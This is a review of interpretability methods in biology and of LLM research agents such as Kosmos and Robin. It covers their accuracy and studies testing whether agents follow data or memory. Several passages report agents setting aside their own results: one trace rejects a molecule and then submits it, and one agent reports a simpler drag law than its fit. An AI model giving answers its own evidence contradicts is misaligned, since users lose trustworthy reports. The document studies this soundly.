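Protein language models learn to predict hidden or upcoming amino acids in millions of protein sequences. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on one of these models, ESM-2, partly in the hope of learning new biology from it. They found that ESM-2 represents a protein using both general features and features specific to one family of proteins.

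Many features match things biologists already know. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) extracted 40,960 features from ESM-2 and compared them with 270 known motifs, short stretches of protein that do a particular job. For each motif, they chose the feature that best separated the amino acids inside it from those outside. The median AUC was 0.88. With so many features to choose from, some will match a motif by luck, so they excluded motifs with few known examples.

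Laboratory data provide a stronger check. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used features that matched existing descriptions of proteins, such as the site where a protein binds a certain molecule. Proteins lost more of their function in experiments when a mutation weakened such a feature at more positions. The autoencoder had not been trained on these experiments, so the features seem to track something relevant to how real proteins work.

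Some matches are less reliable. The paper on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, reported a feature for prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterial genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on other genomes. The feature identified prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier that also used Evo 2.

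A feature can also match known biology without revealing cause and effect. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off features in two models of gene activity, Geneformer and scGPT, and measured how other features responded. He compared the results with laboratory experiments that had turned down individual genes. The direction of the effect agreed in 56.4% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. He concludes that the models had learned which genes tend to be active together, rather than which genes control others. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about the same two models. Switching off a feature shows what causes the model's output, but it shows what happens in a cell only if the model has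 learned the cell's causal structure.

### The search for new findings

None of these projects reports a new biological finding that began as an unnamed feature and was then confirmed in a laboratory, though several have produced candidates. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, for instance, suggests that certain amino acids, whose role was previously unknown, may help nanobodies, a type of small antibody, withstand heat. Hou and colleagues used features to design more stable proteins, but tested the designs only on a computer.

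*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The team trained a simple classifier on features from the protein model ESMC, leaving out one class of enzymes at a time. The classifier placed the left-out enzymes in the right one of seven broad groups 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a method based on short stretches of sequence. This result is useful evidence of transfer to unfamiliar enzymes. The team also lists 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes, but it found them by searching existing descriptions for enzyme-related keywords, not by using the features. These candidates have not yet been tested in experiments.

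The result closest to a discovery concerns Alzheimer's disease. Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, can detect the disease from fragments of DNA in blood. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining models, combined a sparse autoencoder with gradient attribution to find out how. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine were closely related to fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to chemical marks on DNA but not to the length of the fragments.

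Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length, using data from 81 people. On 25 people from a separate study, it achieved an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a classifier based on the chemical marks. The fragment-length classifier did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, so it was probably not picking up a general sign of brain disease. But with only 25 people, the plausible AUC ranges were wide: 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for the chemical marks. Because these ranges overlap, the advantage of fragment length is uncertain.

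Goodfire acknowledges that its analysis can't show whether fragment length reflects the disease or how people collected the data. Models can easily pick up differences in data collection, as the X-ray networks did when they recognised hospitals. Still, the finding narrowed a very large search to one measurable quantity, which other researchers can now test on more patients.

### Interpreting patterns of brain activity

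Scientists also have to name patterns found by methods older than neural networks. *Transforming Behavioral Neuroscience Discovery with In-Context Learning and AI-Enhanced Tensor Methods* (Goulart, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) examines how mice learn to tell a dangerous place from a safe one. The team recorded between 948 and 2,339 neurons in each mouse over 33 trials. The recordings form a three-dimensional table, or tensor, with an entry for every combination of trial, moment and neuron.

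Tensor decomposition splits such a table into a few components. In the standard version, each component has a strength for each trial, each moment and each neuron. If a component has strength 2 for one trial, 3 for one moment and 0.5 for one neuron, it contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to that neuron's activity at that point. The components add up to an approximation of the original table. A component might include neurons that are active together whenever the mouse is in the dangerous place, but the method doesn't provide that description.

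Goulart and colleagues gave this job to a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. Neuroscientists supplied a relevant neuroscience paper and five plots of earlier components, each with a written interpretation and a score from 1 to 5 for how well existing research supported it. The model then had to interpret and score new plots.

The team tested it on 12 components that its own experts had already interpreted. Agreement on the scores, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were by one point. On two components that nobody had interpreted before, the expert gave scores of 1 and 3, and the model gave 1 and 2.

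But two interpreters can give a component the same score and still disagree about what the component means. For one component, the experts linked the activity mainly to a familiar place and thought the mouse was learning to recognise its surroundings. The model's interpretation focused on activity early and late in training, when the mouse may have been first forming a memory and later strengthening it. Both gave a score of 3. For another component, the experts saw high activity in the threatening and familiar places, while the model identified peaks in the threatening and safe ones.

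The study shows that a model given a few examples can write plausible first drafts of interpretations, which Goulart and colleagues present as a starting point for experts. It doesn't show how often those drafts are true. The judges belonged to the team, and no experiment tested either their interpretations or the model's.

### Can a second model supply the names?

Naming a feature requires knowledge from outside the model. A protein model trained only on sequences doesn't contain descriptions such as "binds metal", and someone who had never studied proteins would learn little from a list of the sequences that activate a feature. According to the nanobody study, naming features still depends heavily on manual analysis by experts.

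A language model can now do some of this interpretation. According to Hu and colleagues, the developers of ESMC used GPT-5 to describe all 16,384 features, far more than a few specialists could easily describe by hand. In the enzyme study, the descriptions of the features that best identified each broad group fitted textbook chemistry. For example, the top feature for one group was described as the arrangement of amino acids known to carry out that group's reactions.

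Fluent labels can still be wrong. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests labels for features in Boltz-1, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A language model proposes a label for each feature, and the researchers turn it into a prediction that could prove false. For instance, a feature labeled "binds metal" should be active in metal-binding proteins that weren't used to choose the label. To avoid checking every feature, the researchers first estimate which ones are likely to be interpretable. This cuts the number of evaluations needed for each interpretable feature by a factor of about 4.4, but it misses nearly half of the interpretable features.

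A second model therefore removes much of the need for a person to name familiar patterns. It has less to draw on when a feature matches nothing in the literature, although it can still propose a hypothesis. Testing a label on more proteins can show that it fits the feature without showing that the feature reflects a cause. For example, a language model could suggest several reasons why people with Alzheimer's might have shorter DNA fragments, including differences in how laboratories handled the blood, but choosing between them would require new samples.

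## How do language-model agents interpret data, and how often are they right?

Given a dataset and a question, a language-model agent can choose the analyses, run them, read the relevant papers and write up what the results mean. Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, does all of this. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Kosmos*. They had scientists check its statements about data, published research and interpretation separately, so the results show which kind of statement is least accurate.

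### One run of Kosmos

A scientist starts a run by supplying a dataset and a research objective in ordinary language. Kosmos then works in cycles:

1. It proposes up to ten tasks, each of which is either an analysis of the data or a search of the literature.
2. Copies of two agents carry out the tasks in parallel. The data-analysis agent writes and runs code in a notebook, a file that keeps code and results together. The literature agent finds and reads papers.
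3. Kosmos adds a summary of each result to a shared record.
4. It consults the record to choose the tasks for the next cycle.

A Kosmos run can last 12 hours. On average, its agents write 42,000 lines of code across 166 analysis tasks and read 1,500 papers across 36 literature tasks. When Kosmos judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports. Each statement cites a notebook or a paper, so readers can trace its source.

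The agents share a record because agents tend to lose track of what they are doing after many steps. The record also lets one agent analyse a gene that another read about in the previous cycle. Mitchener and colleagues call it a "world model", but it stores what the agents have found so far, not the rules that produce the data. It is part of the scaffold and wasn't learned by the base model in training. In a later blog post, *How We Built Kosmos*, White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) define the world model as the agent's predictions of how experiments will turn out, which is closer to the usual meaning.

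### Why cooling protects a mouse's brain

One test used data from a mouse experiment that was still unpublished, so Kosmos couldn't have read the answer. The experimenters had activated neurons that control body temperature. Some of the mice cooled into a state like torpor, which protected their brains from injury. Other mice had the same neurons activated in a warm enclosure, which stopped them cooling, and they got no protection. The dataset gave the amounts of many metabolites (small molecules) in the brains of six cooled mice, five warm ones and six controls.

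The scientists told Kosmos about the protective effect and asked which metabolic changes might explain it. Kosmos checked that the groups were comparable, put the metabolite amounts on a logarithmic scale because they varied widely, and looked for differences between the groups. The strongest changes involved nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Most of their precursors had decreased, while several finished nucleotides had increased.

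Cells can build nucleotides from scratch or recycle used parts, and recycling takes less energy. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling more. Its literature agent found papers reporting that cells do this when they are cold or short of oxygen.

The experimenters had reached the same explanation. Nine of the top fifteen metabolites on Kosmos's list were also on theirs, and the estimated changes were almost identical, with an R² of 0.998. The close numerical match mainly shows that Kosmos calculated correctly, because both analyses used the same measurements. The shared explanation is better evidence of interpretation, since Kosmos had to connect a list of molecules with the ways cells save energy. It doesn't show how much of the explanation came from the data and how much from background knowledge, but tests with altered evidence can distinguish the two.

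Kosmos then went further than the experimenters and tried to rule out the possibility that the brains were building more nucleotides from scratch. If they were, it reasoned, the amounts of raw material and finished nucleotide should be correlated. It found no strong correlation and rejected the idea.

The data couldn't settle this question because they showed only how much of each molecule was present at one moment. Suppose a brain makes ten units of a nucleotide per minute and uses ten. The amount present stays the same whether eight units come from recycling and two are made from scratch, or the other way round. Distinguishing these cases would require measuring how quickly material moves along each route. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

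Neither analysis showed that recycling protects the brain. Cooling changes many things at once, so a direct test would have to block the recycling in cooled mice and see whether the protection disappeared. Mitchener and colleagues also mention that in preliminary runs on this dataset and two others, the results varied with how people had prepared the data. Kosmos's close agreement with the experimenters therefore came from a version of the data that suited it.

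### How many statements were accurate?

For the accuracy test, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. The scientists who judged the statements couldn't see Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited. They repeated the analyses and did their own literature searches. The counts below are the only whole numbers that fit the published percentages and the total of 102. The last column gives a standard 95% interval for each percentage.

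| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Percentage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis (interpretation) | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be from about a third to three quarters. The uncertainty is larger still because statements from the same report can share a mistake. Kosmos is still probably worse at interpretation than at analysis. If it were equally good at both, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time.

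The 57.9% is the share of synthesis statements that the scientists judged to be reasonable inferences from the report's findings, which they were told to assume were correct. If each inference rested on one data-analysis finding, and errors in the findings and the inferences were independent, only about 50% (0.855 × 0.579) of the synthesis statements would be reasonable inferences from accurate findings. Those inferences could still turn out to be false explanations.

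One approved inference concerned two molecules that rose together only in the cooled mice. Kosmos attributed this to temperature rather than to the activated neurons, which was sensible because the same neurons were activated in the warm mice.

One rejected interpretation concerned a type of fat in cell membranes. This fat made up 31.0% of a larger class of fats in the cooled mice, 30.0% in the warm mice and 30.6% in the controls. The controls did not differ significantly from either group. Kosmos presented the small shift as an adaptation that could help membranes work in the cold. The scientist doubted that so small a difference mattered, and pointed out that the intermediate value in the controls counted against the idea. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos's interpretations usually go wrong because it tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important.

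Some data analysis mistakes were simpler. Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between the same type of fat and another molecule in the warm mice. The scientist who repeated the analysis found that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the animals, and that the real correlation was weak and not significant.

The test slightly favored Kosmos. When a scientist couldn't judge a statement because it was unclear or incomplete, the developers clarified it and asked again, whereas ordinary users have to interpret the original statement themselves.

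Seven research groups estimated that a 20-cycle run did work that would have taken them about six months. The developers estimated about four months, assuming 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis. But the reports from one run contain roughly 75 to 100 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about 15 to 20 of them will be wrong, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to identify which ones.

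### A weak link and a new mechanism

Kosmos's work on type 2 diabetes shows how a weak result can end up in a detailed explanation. Kosmos was investigating a DNA variant associated with a lower risk of the disease. The variant seemed likely to affect the binding of 12 proteins that switch genes on or off. Kosmos searched several databases to see whether any of the 12 was known to control the five genes near the variant. It found one significant match, the protein ATF3 (p = 0.042).

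If Kosmos tested each of the 12 proteins once and none had a real link to the genes, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004. Unless the p-value of 0.042 was already corrected for the number of tests, it is weak evidence, yet Kosmos included ATF3 in the mechanism it reported. Mitchener and colleagues found independent evidence that one of the five genes, SSR1, is involved. That makes SSR1 a better candidate, but it doesn't show that ATF3 controls it.

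The finding presented as a new clinical discovery has better support. Alzheimer's disease affects the entorhinal cortex, a brain region important for memory, earlier than most other regions. A research group gave Kosmos data on gene activity in the brains of mice of different ages and asked why neurons in the entorhinal cortex are so vulnerable. Kosmos found that one gene, *Atp10a*, became less active in these neurons with age. The gene makes a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fats on the inner side of the cell's membrane. Kosmos also looked at whether other flippases might compensate, but nine of those had declined as well.

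It then proposed that the fats end up on the outside of the neuron, where they act as an "eat-me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. If so, the genes that microglia use to respond to the signal should become more active with age, and they did. The group that collected the data had not thought of this mechanism.

The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in mouse data from another laboratory, and a similar one in data from people with early Alzheimer's, so the first result is unlikely to be a fluke. But all three datasets record gene activity, so they can't show that microglia eat the neurons or that a loss of flippases is the reason.

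### A column that Kosmos overlooked

Sometimes an agent goes wrong because it misses something in the dataset itself. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that a molecular geneticist at Stanford University gave Kosmos a table with 30 million rows. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished two types of DNA region. After the geneticist corrected it, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed.

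This is one second-hand account with little detail, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen. It resembles the heart rates of zero in the pneumonia records because the missing context concerned one particular table. The geneticist had to supply only the context that Kosmos needed to reach the finding, not the finding itself.

Kosmos needed similar help in the solar-cell run of the 2025 tests. In their instructions, the scientists warned Kosmos that it had previously miscalculated one measure of a cell's performance from the raw data, and told it to use the values in a summary table instead.

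Edison has since changed Kosmos. White and colleagues say that scientists couldn't intervene during a run in 2025, but that the system now discusses the approach with users and responds to feedback. They recall that the old version once answered a question about taking two allergy tablets in a day by building a complex model of how the drug moves through the body. Edison Scientific's *Expanding Kosmos data access capabilities* explains that Kosmos can also find public datasets by itself and use them to check its findings. Both changes should help with errors like the overlooked column, if someone notices the problem or a second dataset exposes it. The 2025 accuracy figures describe the older system, and White and colleagues don't give new ones.

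White and colleagues also removed much of the old scaffold. Earlier versions sent each task to an agent with specially made tools. By 2026, base models had become good enough at coding that Edison no longer needed those tools and let a single agent write whatever code it needed.

### Robin's laboratory results

Robin, an earlier system from many of the researchers who built Kosmos, also alternates between reading papers and analysing data. It was designed mainly to find treatments. Kosmos writes nearly ten times as much code per run. According to Zhang, *Nature* published Robin in May 2026 alongside Google's Co-Scientist, which generates hypotheses.

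Robin's main project was to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, and proposed drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells in a laboratory, and Robin analysed the results and chose what to test next. One of its candidates was ripasudil, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma.

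Testing drugs on cells gives Robin an advantage over a system that only analyses an existing dataset, because the test is an intervention. It could also prove Robin's guesses wrong, whether or not an expert found them reasonable. Still, an effect on cells in a dish is far from a treatment for patients, and the project doesn't show how often Robin's interpretations are right in general.

### Carrying out a whole study

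An interpretation depends on the analysis behind it, and agents still get many long analyses wrong. The original BixBench, a benchmark for agents in computational biology, has 205 questions about 61 analyses (*Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, 2026). Its successor, *BixBench3*, has much larger tasks. Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) at Edison Scientific gave 13 models the raw data from 20 published studies and asked them to reproduce 138 results, such as tables showing which genes had become more active.

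Each agent received a research objective and instructions that named the tools, settings and comparisons to use. A program then compared the agent's files with the published ones, and a file passed if it scored at least 0.80. The team set this threshold with the help of experts so that a passing file would keep the main biological meaning of the original.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced an average of 48% of the results per task. Kimi K3 reached 47%, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 46%. Claude Opus 5 scored 41%, partly because it put some files in the wrong format. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. The models did much worse with large datasets, averaging 10% on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data and 37% on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes.

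Agents also had difficulty with long chains of analysis, but their pass rate didn't fall steadily with each step. It averaged 30% for results that came directly from the raw data, 44% for those two steps away and 24% for those three or more steps away. The rise at two steps may be because a table of raw counts can differ from the published one in many details and still lead to much the same list of important genes.

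In the nine-step process from 1996, these tasks cover the steps from cleaning the data to mining it, after people have chosen the goal and the methods. So they don't test whether an agent can decide what to analyse, and they hardly test interpretation. The published results also count as correct in the scoring, although some of the original studies may contain mistakes. The tests were finished before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the best current score may be higher.

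### When human experts disagree

The accuracy figures for agents would be more informative alongside figures for people, who often disagree about what a dataset shows. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine found no significant effect.

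The teams' estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. A value of 1 means no difference, so the lowest estimate corresponds to slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, and the highest to nearly three times the odds. Much of the teams' choice was about which other variables to account for, such as a player's position or league, and they used 21 different combinations. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs explained much of the variation in the estimates.

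Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) found something similar with brain scans of 108 people making gambling decisions. Seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses, and no two analysed the scans in exactly the same way. On average, about a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis.

These studies make it harder to say what counts as an error by Kosmos. When one expert rejects a statement, another might have accepted it, especially if it is an interpretation. The teams in the football study disagreed over reasonable choices, but nobody would defend a mistake such as mixing up the values for different mice.

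The studies also do not show whether people would have done better than 57.9%. The human teams answered questions someone else had set, while Kosmos chose many of its own, and nobody graded the teams' explanations the way scientists graded Kosmos's. For a fair comparison, several experts and several runs of Kosmos would have to analyze the same dataset, and judges would have to grade all the reports without knowing who or what had written them. Repeated runs would matter because, as Mitchener and colleagues warn, Kosmos may not reach the same discoveries each time. Even if the runs agreed, they could all be making the same mistake, because they would share a base model.

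## Do these agents follow the data or what they already know?

A mining program such as AutoClass works only from the data it is given, which is why astronomers had to name its groups. A language model also has background knowledge, and can often use it to answer a question about a dataset without opening the file. That knowledge helps with interpretation, but it can also override the data. Accuracy figures like those for Kosmos can't show how often this happens, because an agent can reach a correct answer from memory.

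In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edited the data and reran the same agents to distinguish answers based on the data from answers based on prior knowledge. An answer that comes from the data should change when the relevant data change.

### Keeping, withdrawing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li used BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions based on published single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in individual cells. Each question comes with the study's data files. A single statistic calculated from the files could settle only 22 of the 193 questions, and for four of those the data didn't support the official answer. That left 18 questions from 13 studies.

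For each question, the researchers made edited copies of the files and recalculated the statistic to confirm that each edit had worked. They also rewrote every file, including the originals, in the same way, because in an early trial one agent detected an edit from an old file name hidden in a file's header.

They tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's agent Claude Code, and two versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol and Terra, in OpenAI's Codex. Each of these agents did every task three times. Sonnet 5 also did each task once in Biomni, an agent for biomedical research. None of the agents had access to the web. The results for the three Claude Code agents were:

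| Version of the files | Edit | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence kept | Shuffle the cells and genes, and rename the cells | Gave the same answer 98% of the time |
| Evidence withdrawn | Remove the gene or cells that decide the question | Stated that the data couldn't settle the question in 35% of runs |
| Evidence reversed | Make the data support another option | Chose the new option in 61% of runs and kept the old one in 30% |

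These agents averaged 95% on the original files. Given only the question and a short background, with no data, they averaged 83%, so the data added just 12 percentage points.

Zhang and Li propose a stricter measure, evidence-grounded accuracy. For a run to count, the agent must answer correctly on the original files. It must also change its answer or say the data can't settle the question when the evidence is missing, and switch to the new answer when the evidence points the other way. On this measure the Claude agents averaged 41%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33%, GPT-5.6 Terra 35% and Biomni 39%.

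The most accurate agents followed the data less closely than some less accurate ones. Sonnet 5 in Claude Code answered every question correctly on the original files, but its evidence-grounded accuracy was 31%. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest accuracy on the original files, 87%, and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, 56%. Six agents are too few to establish a trend, and part of Haiku's lead came from switching to another answer without mentioning that anything was missing. If only explicit statements that something is missing count, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

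### One question and sixteen runs

One question is which of four genes (PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7) identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is the gene with the highest score, calculated as its average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. In the original file that gene is PECAM1, and the agents chose it in all 16 runs.

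Zhang and Li then deleted PECAM1 from the file, but all 16 runs still chose it. Opus 5.5 noted that the gene wasn't in the dataset and picked it anyway as "the only option left". Only Haiku's three runs stated that the data couldn't settle the question.

In the reversed version, the researchers swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so PAX7 became the gene most specific to endothelial cells. Haiku switched to PAX7 in all three of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra in two of three. The other 11 runs stayed with PECAM1. Ordinary accuracy on this question is 16 out of 16, but evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16, or 19%.

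The benchmark marks every answer against the original key, so on the reversed file it gives full marks to the 11 runs that ignored the new evidence and none to the five that followed it. A language model that graded the whole analysis did little better. Across all the Claude runs, a run that followed the reversed evidence had about an 11% chance of outscoring one that didn't. That chance rose to 82% when Zhang and Li told the grader that matching the official answer wasn't enough.

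### Hiding the gene names

An agent might ignore reversed evidence because it analyses the data badly, or because it already has an answer. To find out which, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions and their data files with a meaningless code, leaving the measurements unchanged.

| Claude agents on the ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
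| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the codes removed nearly all the help from memory. The agents could still do the analysis, getting 91% right with the data. Because the researchers changed only the names, this is strong evidence that recognising the genes made the agents less likely to follow reversed evidence. The two GPT models changed in the same way.

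The test with coded names is weaker evidence about why agents behave this way. A familiar name prompts an agent to recall an answer, but it also lets the agent see that a file contradicts known biology and may contain a mistake. The codes remove both effects at once. Agents also followed reversed evidence in 62% of runs on questions they could answer without data, and in 57% of runs on other questions. If memory were the whole problem, they should have followed it less often on the questions they could answer without data.

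Hiding the names helped less when the evidence was missing. The agents still received 52% of the marks for the original answer, down from 79%. They often checked the three genes left in the file, found that none fitted, and chose the missing fourth. This process of elimination uses the data, and it is sensible if one of the four options has to be right.

The multiple-choice format explains part of the result. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the agents' score for giving the original answer on the files with missing evidence fell from 77% to 31% across all 18 questions. The agents never chose the new option on the original files. The option made less difference on the files with reversed evidence, where the score fell only from 30% to 21%.

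### When distrusting the data is reasonable

A biologist who opened the swapped file would probably suspect a labelling error, since PAX7 is a well-known marker of muscle stem cells. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, uses Bayes' rule to describe when evidence should overturn a familiar answer:

odds for the new answer after the data = odds before the data × how many times likelier the data are if the new answer is true

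Suppose a biologist starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against PAX7, and the data are 100 times more likely if the right answer is PAX7 than if it is PECAM1. The odds are still 10 to 1 against PAX7, so keeping PECAM1 is rational. For a less settled question, such as which type of cell becomes more common in a disease, the starting odds might be only 3 to 1 against the new answer. Equally strong evidence would then make the odds about 33 to 1 in its favor.

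Agents hardly distinguished between surprising reversals, which on this reasoning they should resist, and ordinary ones, which they should accept. Zhang and Li found that agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only 67% of the time, compared with 61% for all reversals. In most runs where agents kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

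Some agents suspected that the data were wrong, and at least one was right about the cause. Zhang and Li had moved the readings for RHO, a gene active in the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. Sonnet 5 found that RHO was most active in cones, concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" from known biology. A careful scientist might have done the same. Zhang and Li object that the agents doubted only evidence that contradicted the expected answer.

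The agents also reported how well the data supported each answer, and these reports were more informative than the answers. After a reversal, only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer claimed full support from the data, compared with 84% of the runs that switched. A user who read these reports would often have seen a warning.

The figures are imprecise because there were only 18 questions. Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence 59% of the time, but the plausible range is 39% to 80%. Agents can also rely more on memory when questions are about published findings than when they are about a new dataset. Zhang and Li tried four genetics problems with invented data, where memory was of little use. The Claude agents changed their answers when the data changed (53%) about as consistently as they gave the same answer when they repeated a task (47%). But they struggled mainly with the analysis on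 these problems. Opus 5.5 solved only 42% of the original versions, Sonnet 5 solved 17% and Haiku 4.5 solved none.

Chauhan's own experiment used neutral variable names, so suspicious labels can't explain its results. An agent running in Claude Code received measurements from simulated worlds and had to find the law behind them. In one world, drag (the force that slows a moving object) grew with speed to the power of 1.6, rather than the power of 1 in the familiar textbook version. In one run, the agent's own fit gave about 1.54, but it reported a power of 1 because that was simpler. Its law still predicted new motion well enough to pass the forecasting test. All five drag runs passed that test, but only one found the right law.

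The gravity runs had the opposite result. In four of five, the agent found that the force fell with distance to the power of 2.3, not Newton's 2. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned runs, and only two of the completed ones used the familiar laws. The study therefore can't measure how much familiarity matters, but it does contain a clear case of an agent setting aside its own result.

Models can also err in the opposite direction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that models choosing experiments overreacted to new results. Their beliefs changed most after the first data arrived, and that first update seemed to erase most of what they had believed before. The difference may arise because a model has firmer expectations about a textbook gene than about the outcome of a particular experiment.

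### How often agents ignore their own results

Zhang and Li compared final answers, whereas Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined the steps agents took to reach an answer. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks were mostly procedural, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out a hidden electrical circuit. The base models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all now old.

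A trace is the record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label a sample of traces in two passes. In the first, it marked each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement and so on, with a supporting quotation. In the second, it drew links between the steps, such as from a result to the judgement it informed. A program then searched the resulting diagrams for fixed patterns. For example, a result with no link to any later reasoning counted as ignored evidence.

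Ignored evidence appeared in 68% of traces. Only 26% showed refutation-driven revision, in which contrary evidence leads the agent to a new hypothesis.

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to identify a molecule from its spectrum. It simulated the spectrum of its candidate, an isopropyl ester, and found that one signal came from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. "So this isn't isopropyl ester," it wrote. It then dismissed the mismatch as a possible simulation error and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

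That is a plain failure, but the 68% is harder to interpret. It is the share of traces with at least one ignored result, not the share of results that agents ignored, so longer runs have more chances to be counted. The labelling rules also counted every tool response as evidence, even confirmation that a file had been saved. This may be why ignored evidence was more common in procedural tasks (82%) than in tasks that required hypotheses (60%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, ignored at least one result in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

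The labelling could also exaggerate the problem. The model was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure about, and each missing link makes a result look ignored. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links. But they were rating what the model had produced, so the check is less informative about links the model had missed.

The 26% revision rate also doesn't measure success, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. The strongest model did revise more often than the others. A table in the study's appendix gives 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. The accompanying text gives 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the table fits the overall 26% much better.

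*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a position paper that shares two authors with the trace study, argues that trained scientists habitually ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong, and that agents don't reliably do this. It adds that people don't do it spontaneously either. Ríos-García and colleagues labelled no traces of human scientists, so their study can't show how far agents fall short of them.

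### Is the fault in the base model or the scaffold?

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked which part of an agent determines its success. They wrote separate sets of questions to estimate each base model's knowledge and reasoning in every domain. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from those estimates, the task and the scaffold.

The base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained. The task environment and the size of the problem the agent faced together accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The researchers conclude that "scaffold engineering alone cannot repair" the failures in reasoning and that developers will have to change how they train base models.

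A share of variation depends on what the researchers chose to compare. Suppose two base models succeed at these rates with three scaffolds:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Scaffold C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 29% | 31% | 49% |
| Stronger model | 69% | 71% | 89% |

With the same models, the scaffold would account for about 0.2% of the variation in a study of scaffolds A and B, but 20% in a study of A and C.

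Ríos-García and colleagues tested two simple scaffolds that run much the same loop. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single text. In the other, it calls tools through a structured format. The researchers acknowledge that they left out more elaborate designs and that their scores reflect what minimal scaffolds achieve. So the 1.5% is good evidence that the choice between these two made little difference on average, but it doesn't rule out that another scaffold would help.

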